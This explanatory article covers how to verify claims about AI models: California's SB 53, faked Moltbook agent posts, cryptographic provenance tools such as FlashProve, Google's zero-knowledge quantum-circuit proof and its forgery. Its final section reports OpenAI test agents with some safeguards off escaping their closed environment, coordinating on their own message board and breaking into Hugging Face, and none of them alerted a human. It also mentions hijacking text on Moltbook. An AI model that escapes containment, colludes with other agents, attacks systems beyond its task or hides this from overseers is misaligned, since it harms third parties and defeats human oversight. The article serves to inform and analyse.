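In September 2025, California's SB 53 made it illegal for developers of the most computationally intensive AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

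The fine depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it applies to large developers, which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. PolicyRisk notes that only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The California Assembly records that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

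A false statement is unprofitable when the cost of faking plus *pL*, the chance of being caught times the resulting loss, exceeds the benefit, *B*. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Suppose a false reassurance lets it launch a week early, which is worth $10 million, and costs nothing to make because staff only have to leave out a bad result. If the chance of being caught and fined is 30 percent, the expected fine for one violation is at most $300,000. Under the abandoned $10 million maximum, it would be at most $3 million. To deter the company, the total loss from being caught would have to exceed about $33 million, so most of it would have to come from lost customers, other lawsuits or several violations at once.

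A larger fine might silence honest people. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that even the current rule will encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption reduces that danger. Large developers also can't stay completely silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They could still say less in interviews and blog posts, where they have no duty to speak.

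The rule covers false alarms as well as false reassurance, but only when they come from the developer. It does not cover a contractor who forges a transcript. It also does not cover ordinary test scores, so SB 53 would not have applied to any of the three episodes.

The law may raise *p* more than it raises *L*. Developers can black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator who doubts a reassuring summary can later compare it with the original.

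## Faked AI transcripts and ways to tie a text to a model

A test record helps an investigator only if it is clear which model produced it. On Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026, readers couldn't tell whether a model or a person had written a post. The site's rules allowed only AI agents to post, while people watched. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Posts soon appeared in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to invent a private language. Elon Musk called the activity the very early stages of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control.

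### Who was writing on Moltbook

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone on the internet. The database listed about 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. That average may be misleading, because Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had used one agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those accounts, the other owners had about 30 agents each.

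The database also exposed the agents' access tokens, the codes that Moltbook accepted as proof of identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with a token could edit or delete that agent's posts. The news site 404 Media found that people could also post as any agent. An agent's name on a post therefore didn't prove that the agent had written it or that the text was unaltered.

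Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. According to Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't*, people selling messaging apps for AI had posted screenshots in which agents seemed to discuss the need for such apps. An MIT Technology Review investigation, summarized in Particle.news' *Moltbook’s AI-Only Spectacle Unravels*, found that people posing as bots had written many of the most viral posts, including one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared.

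Li tried to measure how much of the activity was the agents' own. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a regular schedule, every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes its timing irregular. For each agent, Li computed

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

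An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has a coefficient of 1.3. Li counted values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks, but only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted often enough to classify. Of those, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one grew out of the platform's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Four accounts had written 32 percent of all comments, with timing coordinated to less than a second.

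These percentages are less precise than they look. An unreliable server can make an agent's posting irregular without any human involvement. Moltbook also went offline for 44 hours. An agent with nineteen gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have a coefficient of variation of 1.45, and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown.

Li treats the shutdown as a test of the method. Moltbook made every agent log in again, which required a person's help. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This gives the method some support, but an owner who quickly notices an outage hasn't necessarily written the posts. Signs of human influence in the text, such as advertising, were not significantly related to the timing.

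Timing also can't show what the owner did. The owner may have typed the post or told the model to write a manifesto against humanity. In the second case, the model wrote every word, but the manifesto shows only that the model follows instructions.

Some of what happened on Moltbook was real. Tens of thousands of agents read and answered one another's posts, on a larger scale than in any earlier experiment. Their conversations were shallow, since 93.8 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the gap between the amount of social output and its substance an "illusion of sociality".

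Moltbook also had real security problems. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory analysis that found text designed to hijack other agents in 2.6 percent of content. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that researchers hijacked the network within days, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites reports of coordinated agents extracting access keys. Fortune (2026) judged that the conversations about exterminating humanity were largely fake, but dismissing everything on Moltbook for that reason would mean missing a real example of how networks of agents can fail.

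### Screenshots, links and signed logs

The table lists ways to support a claim that a text came from a particular model, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can show | Whom readers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What the sender says the model wrote | The sender |
| Shared link | The provider's site holds this conversation | The provider |
| Signed log | The provider vouched for this text | The provider |
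| Hash commitment | A file existed by a certain date and has not changed | For the date, whoever recorded it; for the file's origin, the sender |
| Secure hardware | A chip ran particular software | The chip's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Particular weights give this output for this input | No company, but the mathematics and the checking program must be sound |

Anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot, so a screenshot is hardly better evidence than the sender's word. Some chatbots let users share a link to a conversation on the provider's own site. An outsider can't easily forge that page, but it may leave out instructions that the user stored in the settings. The provider can also delete the page.

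Rerunning a prompt once is a weak test of whether a transcript is genuine. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services give varying answers even at "temperature 0", the setting at which the model always picks the most likely token. A genuine transcript may therefore not reappear. Many reruns can show how common the behaviour is, if the developer has not changed the model since the transcript was made.

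A provider could instead attach a digital signature to every reply, covering the prompt, the answer, the model version and the time. If the developer in the power-grid case had done this, the contractor could show the legislator the signature, and the developer could hardly deny that the conversation took place. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating people want to detect.

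A developer can sign a false record, which is a serious weakness when it offers its log as reassurance. This matters less when the log is alarming, since developers rarely have a reason to forge evidence against their own models. But the signing has to be automatic, because a developer that can choose which replies to sign will leave out the embarrassing ones.

### Fingerprints and secure chips

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. If someone publishes the fingerprint of a transcript today and the transcript itself next year, readers can confirm that the transcript existed today and hasn't changed since. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise people could guess short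 contents, such as "passed" or "failed", and check each guess against the fingerprint.

One fingerprint can cover a thousand transcripts. The sender builds a Merkle tree by hashing each transcript, then hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeating the pairing until only one fingerprint is left. To show later that a particular transcript was among the thousand, the sender reveals it along with ten fingerprints from the tree, and anyone can then recompute the final one.

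A forger can commit to an invented transcript as easily as an honest sender can commit to a real one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses commitments to check an output's origin. The provider commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, and the checker asks to see randomly chosen parts of it. If half the parts are false, ten random checks will miss them all about one time in 1,000, but small changes are much harder to catch. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method cut the time needed to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

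Secure hardware can help readers check which model produced a reply without relying on the provider's word alone. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the software it is about to run and signs it with that key. That software can then hash the model's weights and sign each reply. Readers compare the fingerprints with published ones. Song points out that readers must then trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip doesn't leak its secrets through side effects such as power use. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the protection on Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which is a problem when the provider under suspicion keeps the chip in its own building.

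### FlashProve

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a model produced an output without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. Such proofs were already possible, but in February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described them as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, free software that reduces this slowdown. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the aim is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

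The provider first commits to the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5 MB commitment for readers to download. The commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider needs a new one to keep the weights hidden.

For each request, the provider then proves that the committed weights produce a given output from a given prompt. It records the intermediate results and encodes them so that a single wrong step shows up in many places. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose the calculation has a million steps, and the encoding yields a polynomial of degree below one million that is zero everywhere only if every step is right. If any step is wrong, the polynomial equals zero at fewer than a million points. The provider commits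 to its values at four million points, so more than three quarters of them will reveal the error. Thirty random checks would all miss it less than once in a billion billion attempts.

FlashProve chooses which positions to check from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't prepare for the checks. Random numbers mixed into the record keep the checked values from revealing the weights.

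Readers can check a reply without the weights or a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. They download the commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each request, then run a checking program, which takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. Anthropic supplies a fast checking program for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The two gave the same result on every test proof. An outside evaluator could use them to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers receive, because replies to the evaluator and to customers should match the same commitment.

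The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, whose leaderboard version had differed from the public download. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 simultaneous requests, and 17 a second with a single request. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

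Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it normally, with the higher figures under the heaviest load. But the provider makes the proofs afterwards, so it doesn't need one for every reply. If it proved one randomly chosen reply in 1,000, its GPU time would rise by 7 to 10 percent.

### What FlashProve does not check

Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, so the legislator's forty-page transcript would be far too long. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A flaw in the checking program could also let a false proof through.

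*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, lists further gaps in FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the model's random choices between tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. A sender could therefore delete a final sentence saying that the attack plan was fiction.

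FlashProve also uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Solberg notes that this version's most likely token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another. If the differences were independent, the two versions would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model may then be unable to prove that a reply is genuine, as Song argues.

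The alternatives also have drawbacks. Song's system checks random parts of the ordinary calculation and allows for rounding, but at its default setting a provider can skip almost half the work and still pass. Sable covers whole replies, including the random choices, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs would gradually leak secret weights, so it suits models whose weights are public. The start-up Attestable announced another system in August 2026 with a context window of about 16,000 tokens, although noze notes that the company labelled its benchmarks as alpha results.

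The biggest obstacle for people raising an alarm is that making a proof requires the model's weights. Anyone can make one for a public model such as Maverick, but the contractor would have to ask the developer for one. If the developer had the software and still refused, it would look suspicious.

### One run in a thousand

Suppose a model writes a usable attack plan once in every 1,000 runs and refuses the rest of the time. A campaigner who runs it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one plan, and can attach valid proof that the model wrote it. But the campaigner doesn't have to mention the refusals or the earlier prompts that never worked.

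A model that wrote such a plan every time would yield the same kind of proof. After 5,000 runs, the model that rarely misbehaves is almost certain to have produced a plan too, so the likelihood ratio between "always" and "once in 1,000" is only about 1.01. A developer can mislead people the other way by proving one refusal and leaving out the plan. A rate of one in 1,000 may be alarming enough for some dangers, but officials need to know the rate.

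The campaigner can close most of this gap by committing to the whole experiment before running it:

1. The campaigner writes a file with the model's fingerprint, the exact prompts, the number of runs and the rule for what counts as an attack plan, and publishes a hash of the file.
2. A public lottery then supplies a random number. Each run's random choices follow from that number and the run's position in the sequence, so the campaigner can't pick lucky ones.
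3. The campaigner completes all 1,000 runs and gets a proof for each, using a system that checks the random choices.
4. The campaigner publishes the file and every result. Readers confirm that the file matches the hash and count any missing run as a refusal, the outcome that helps the campaigner least.

A developer trying to reassure readers would follow the same steps, but readers would count any missing run as one that produced an attack plan. If one of 1,000 runs produces a plan, readers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180.

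*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar bundle of proofs for a model's answers to a whole dataset. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 full-length requests would take one H100 about two and a half hours, and checking them would take nearly five hours on an ordinary processor. Checkers could save time by testing only 50 of the requests at random, but they would then have only a 5 percent chance of finding a single attack plan that the developer had replaced with a refusal.

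The campaigner could still publish hashes of 100 experiments and reveal only the one that worked. Preventing this requires a public list of every experiment and who registered it. The campaigner could also try thousands of prompts in private before writing the file, and the published rate would then be accurate only for the chosen prompts. As with the blackmail study, readers would need a log of the earlier attempts, or an outside evaluator who repeats the experiment with new prompts on the same subject.

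## Google's secret proof and the forgery that passed

Proving what an AI model wrote usually means publishing the text, which is a bad idea if the text is a working attack plan. Researchers at Google faced the same difficulty in March 2026, when they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break widely used encryption with fewer computing resources. They published a zero-knowledge proof that the method existed instead of the method itself. This was a public test, outside AI, of the tool that people most often propose for proving a dangerous capability without revealing it.

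### A cheaper attack on encryption

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much secure web traffic rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses a set of points and a formula that "adds" any two of them to give a third. To make a key, the owner picks a secret number *k*, adds together *k* copies of a fixed starting point, and publishes the result. No publicly known method is practical for recovering *k* from the published point on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Most of that algorithm's computation is adding points.

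The resources such an attack would need depend largely on the number of *logical qubits* and the number of *Toffoli gates*. Logical qubits are the machine's memory, and each is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1, and they account for most of the running time.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced a circuit, or sequence of operations, that adds two points using at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack needs 28 such additions. Looking up the points takes another 16 qubits, and about 197,000 more gates per addition, so the total is 1,191 qubits and about 81 million gates (28 × 2.9 million). The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, with roughly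 twice as many qubits. A second Google circuit used more qubits (1,425) but fewer gates (2.1 million). The researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in minutes, but nobody has such a machine. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, puts the record in July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits.

Google's team had always published its circuits before, but Craig Gidney, who designed the new ones, recalls meeting objections this time. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that a powerful enough quantum computer might arrive before some companies had replaced their encryption, and a published circuit might then help attackers more than defenders. Saying nothing would have left defenders overestimating how much time they had. Publishing only the numbers was also risky.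 Babbush and Neven (2026) point out in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported estimate could itself do damage. Google chose the proof as a compromise among these risks. It discussed the release with the US government beforehand and urged other research teams to follow its example.

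### Proving that a program ran

Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input and does the following:

1. It publishes a hash of the circuit.
2. It generates 9,024 pseudorandom test inputs from the circuit's own data.
3. It runs the circuit on every input and compares each answer with the correct sum.
4. It counts the qubits and Toffoli gates, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count exceeds the stated limit.

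An ordinary computer can run these tests because this kind of circuit, given one definite input, behaves like an ordinary calculation. Only the attack needs a quantum computer, which would apply the circuit to a vast number of inputs at once.

Google ran the program inside SP1, software that simulates a simple processor and proves what that processor did. SP1 records the processor's state after every instruction, writes the rules for moving from one state to the next as equations, and proves that the equations hold without revealing the states. Google's proof showed that the testing program had accepted some circuit, and revealed nothing about the circuit except its hash and the limits on its size.

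The random tests cannot show that the circuit is always right. If it is wrong on a share *e* of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 independent tests is

(1 − *e*)^9,024

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
| 1% | less than 1 in 10^39 |
| 0.1% | about 0.0001, or 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | about 41% |

The attack can work with an imperfect circuit. If the error rates of the 28 additions add up, a circuit that is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs would spoil at most about 3 percent of attempts.

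This arithmetic assumes that the prover took whatever test inputs came up. Google's method derives the inputs from the circuit, so a prover can't pick easy ones directly. But a prover can add two operations that cancel each other out, which changes the circuit's data without changing what it computes. The program then generates 9,024 new inputs. Someone with a circuit that is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs would need to try about 8,300 such variants, on average, before one passed. A circuit that is wrong on 1 percent would need more than 10^39, which is too many to try. The proof therefore gives strong assurance that the circuit is right on 99 percent of inputs, but not that it is right on 99.9 percent.

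People have done this in ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to shrink the same kind of circuit, which adopted Google's testing method. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) classified 400 accepted improvements and found that 19 consisted mainly of redrawing the test inputs. About half of the improvements they audited included a redraw alongside a real change. They also adapted the contest's best circuit as of July for use in the full attack and tested it on 100,000 fresh inputs. It was right on 99.81 percent of them, with no detectable difference between its error rate and the original circuit's. At that rate, a circuit would pass 9,024 unselected tests only about once in 30 million tries. A later paper on the circuits, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, describes a pass as finite-sample evidence rather than a proof for all inputs.

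There is no sign that Google redrew its inputs. Errors this rare would hardly weaken the attack, but they could matter a great deal in a proof about something that must never fail. Like the campaigner who runs an AI model 1,000 times, a prover could prevent the problem by committing to the circuit first and then taking the random numbers from a public lottery.

The proof also covered only one step of the attack. Google supported its estimates of physical qubits and running time with ordinary engineering arguments, which readers had to judge for themselves. The proof did not show who or what had designed the circuit. An AI developer could use the same method to prove that it has a working software exploit without publishing it, but not that its model found the exploit.

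### Zero Toffoli gates

On 17 April, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would be better than both of Google's circuits. Google's original software accepted the proof, but the claim was false. Keegan Ryan forged the proof and published it to show that the testing program had flaws.

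One flaw was that the program, to save computing time, did not check that every instruction in the secret circuit was one of the 18 it was meant to handle. Ryan found an invalid instruction that made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it.

The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as both input and output, which let the circuit reset a qubit to zero at any point. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so clearing temporary results takes more work in a real quantum circuit, and this is a large part of why these circuits are hard to design. Without that restriction, Ryan could write what was essentially an ordinary calculation. His first version still used 1,288 qubits, and he had to improve the arithmetic to get below Google's 1,175. The final circuit performed about 6 million Toffoli gates, and the program counted none of them.

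The cryptography worked as designed. The forged proof correctly showed that the program had run and accepted a circuit, but the program should have rejected the circuit. The claim of zero Toffoli gates revealed the forgery, because no circuit can do this arithmetic without them. A forger who wanted to be believed could have stated a plausible limit, such as 2 million, and the program would have accepted that too.

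Google fixed the program and issued new proofs. It had also changed how it computed the circuits' hashes, so the published hashes no longer matched the originals. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same, which outsiders can't confirm without seeing them. This uncertainty matters little for the main claim, since each new proof is independent of the old ones.

Google's scientific claim still stands, because a flaw that lets false proofs through doesn't make a true claim false. But until the repair, the original proof was much weaker evidence than the tiny probabilities in the table suggest. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that someone without a real circuit would find and use such a flaw, the likelihood ratio of a valid proof would be at most about 100, however unlikely a bad circuit was to pass the tests by luck.

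Other proof systems have had similar problems. Chaliasos and Pham report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* (2026) that their AI auditing tool found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system of the same type as SP1. The flaw let a dishonest prover forge the result of one kind of calculation, and OpenVM's developers have since fixed it. AI tools can evidently help people find such flaws before forgers do, but forgers can use them too.

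Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had published its program with good instructions. A second, independently written testing program would have made the forgery harder, because it probably would not have accepted the same invalid instruction.

### Who believed the proof

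Google wanted the proof to convince outsiders, keep the circuit secret and encourage people to replace vulnerable encryption, but achieving one of these goals didn't guarantee achieving the others.

Many specialists quickly accepted the claim. Within a day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a "bombshell" in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* and told people to upgrade their encryption. One of his readers objected that Google had published only a hash, which could belong to any file. Gidney and another reader explained that the proof tied the hash to a circuit that had passed the tests. The objector then agreed that the scheme looked plausible, although the program they were all discussing would have accepted a forgery.

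Google's reputation was therefore probably much of the reason people believed the claim. Its team had a long record of openly published circuits that others had checked. An unknown researcher would have had less of a reputation to rely on, so the same proof would have mattered more. Some readers remained unimpressed for a different reason. One called the announcement technically competent but thought that the proof felt "a bit like marketing" and that the main obstacle was still building the machine, which no proof about a circuit could have addressed.

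### Two months of secrecy

The best confirmation of Google's claim came at the start of June, when Schrottenloher (2026) made the secret public. He published a circuit with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, along with the code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. He tested it on 10,000 random inputs, although to save time he simulated whole arithmetic steps rather than single gates. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, calculates that the secret had lasted 63 days.

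Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, worked from Google's earlier papers. Adding two points involves a division, which takes more computation than any other step, and quantum circuits usually do it with a version of Euclid's algorithm. A circuit can save memory by running the algorithm once, keeping only a compact record of its decisions, and then replaying those decisions to get the answer, so it doesn't have to hold all the intermediate numbers at once. Google's team had already described this technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney says the team knew that anyone could make the connection, and never expected the secret to last the year.

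| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 counted, 6 million performed | Yes, but not a valid quantum circuit |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
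| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on the problem could rise a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry about wasting years on something impossible. Finally, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten.

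The contest supports the first of these, since Gidney says it was a direct consequence of Google's paper. More than 100 people took part, many of them using AI agents to write and test circuits. By late July they had cut the product of qubits and gates to less than half of Google's, though on a slightly easier task in which one of the two points is known in advance. The adapted version in the table does not have that advantage and is still below Google's limits on both qubits and gates. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an open circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's limit on gates.

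Google had also helped its imitators by publishing an exact target and an automatic test of whether a circuit met it. It had to publish both to make its claim checkable, but they are also what an AI system needs to search for a solution. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits for eight tasks and a separate program scored them. The models beat the best known designs on seven tasks, and on the eighth they found a new way to do the resource-intensive division step. As AI systems improve at this kind of search, a secret that comes with a public test will probably last even less time.

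### The case for withholding

Babbush and colleagues base their case on ordinary practice in computer security. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes the details once a repair is available. The wait can be much longer for flaws that are hard to fix. Replacing the cryptography of a whole currency is very hard, and part of it is impossible. About 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an old format that exposes their public keys, and many of the owners have lost the private keys needed to move them.

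This explains why someone might delay publication, but not when the delay should end. If some coins can never be made safe, waiting until every coin is safe would mean never publishing. Trail of Bits adds that a proof of existence can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders use the technical details too.

Aaronson had drawn a comparison with the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respects rejected it. They told him that decades of experience favoured publishing, and that if it frightened people still using vulnerable systems, perhaps they needed to be frightened.

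A more troubling argument is that Google revealed too much. Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, expects lawyers and security officials to conclude from the episode that partial disclosure fails and silence works. He cites IBM researchers who discovered a powerful code-breaking technique in 1974 and kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request. Outsiders did not rediscover it until the late 1980s. A single example from a time when few people studied the subject is weak evidence, but it fits Gidney's point that announcing a solution makes others look for it.

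Ivezic still favours openness. If laboratories stop publishing, outsiders can't tell a laboratory that has found nothing from one hiding a breakthrough, and frauds can say their evidence is secret. He suggests asking anyone who claims to have broken a code to demonstrate it on a public example, perhaps by producing a valid signature for a key they were never given. Google couldn't have done that without a large quantum computer.

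The case for secrecy is also weaker here because no attacker had a machine that could run the circuit in 2026. Replacing encryption takes years, so a two-month delay protected almost nobody. The case for withholding is much stronger when attackers could use a method the same day, as with an exploit for software already in use. Even then, secrecy works only if nobody else finds or publishes an equivalent. On the day of Google's announcement, the company Oratomic openly published its own estimates for a different type of quantum computer. Another quantum computing company, IonQ, later released a complete blueprint for an attack, despite Google's appeal to other teams.

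### Who acted on the warning

There is little evidence that the proof led anyone to replace their encryption. Google had already set itself a 2029 deadline for doing so when it published the paper. On 22 June the White House issued an executive order to speed up the switch in the federal government, but nobody has shown that Google's paper prompted it, and Oratomic's paper had made a similar case. Even if Google's paper contributed, the proof may not have, since an openly published circuit would have supported the same warning. Gidney, who had good reason to be proud of the experiment, called its benefits negligible.

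## The Hugging Face break-in and the outside investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI had less choice about what to reveal than Google had with its circuit, because OpenAI's AI agents had left traces on another company's computers. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software, with some of their safeguards switched off. The tests ran in a closed environment, but agents running on both models got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems. The blackmail study was a staged demonstration, whereas nobody had designed OpenAI's test to see whether agents would attack a real company.

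### Two companies, one intruder

Hugging Face gave the first public account of the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It said an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let people into a system. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and concluded that an AI system had run the whole attack. It had told the police. Its records could prove the break-in but didn't show whose AI was responsible, and the company wrongly guessed that someone had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used a freely available model that had none.

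OpenAI made the connection four days later. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. Staff then found files that the agents had stored in an outside account, including some Hugging Face credentials, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew the intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

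This match is very hard to explain away. OpenAI could not have copied the details from Hugging Face's public post, which said that the intruder took credentials but not which ones, and did not mention the server or the account. Two companies are also very unlikely to end up with the same secret keys by chance. Each company had collected its records before comparing them with the other's, whereas the reports of uranium from Niger seemed to confirm one another because they came from the same forged letters.

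The later agreement between Hugging Face and OpenAI is weaker evidence. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to it. By then the two companies were investigating together, so a mistake by one could easily have ended up in both accounts.

### What an admission proves

OpenAI's announcement was also an *admission against interest*, a statement that harms whoever makes it. It exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and to the charge that it could not control its own models. Suppose a developer whose models had carried out such an attack would admit it within a week 30 percent of the time, and an innocent developer would claim responsibility, by mistake or for publicity, 0.1 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 300. A developer that wants to look powerful has safer options than confessing to a break-in that the police already know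 about, although publicity is still a conceivable motive because OpenAI's post called the abilities involved state of the art.

That ratio applies only to the parts of the account that damage OpenAI. OpenAI also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the break-in, and that the safeguards on its public products would have detected it. Those statements help OpenAI, so they need support from another source.

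### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face's records could not show what had happened inside OpenAI or why. For that, OpenAI brought in two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of data were incomplete.

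| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too little time and data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Investigators found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Data covered a little over 90 percent of activity on the agents' message board |

The agents created the message board themselves. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

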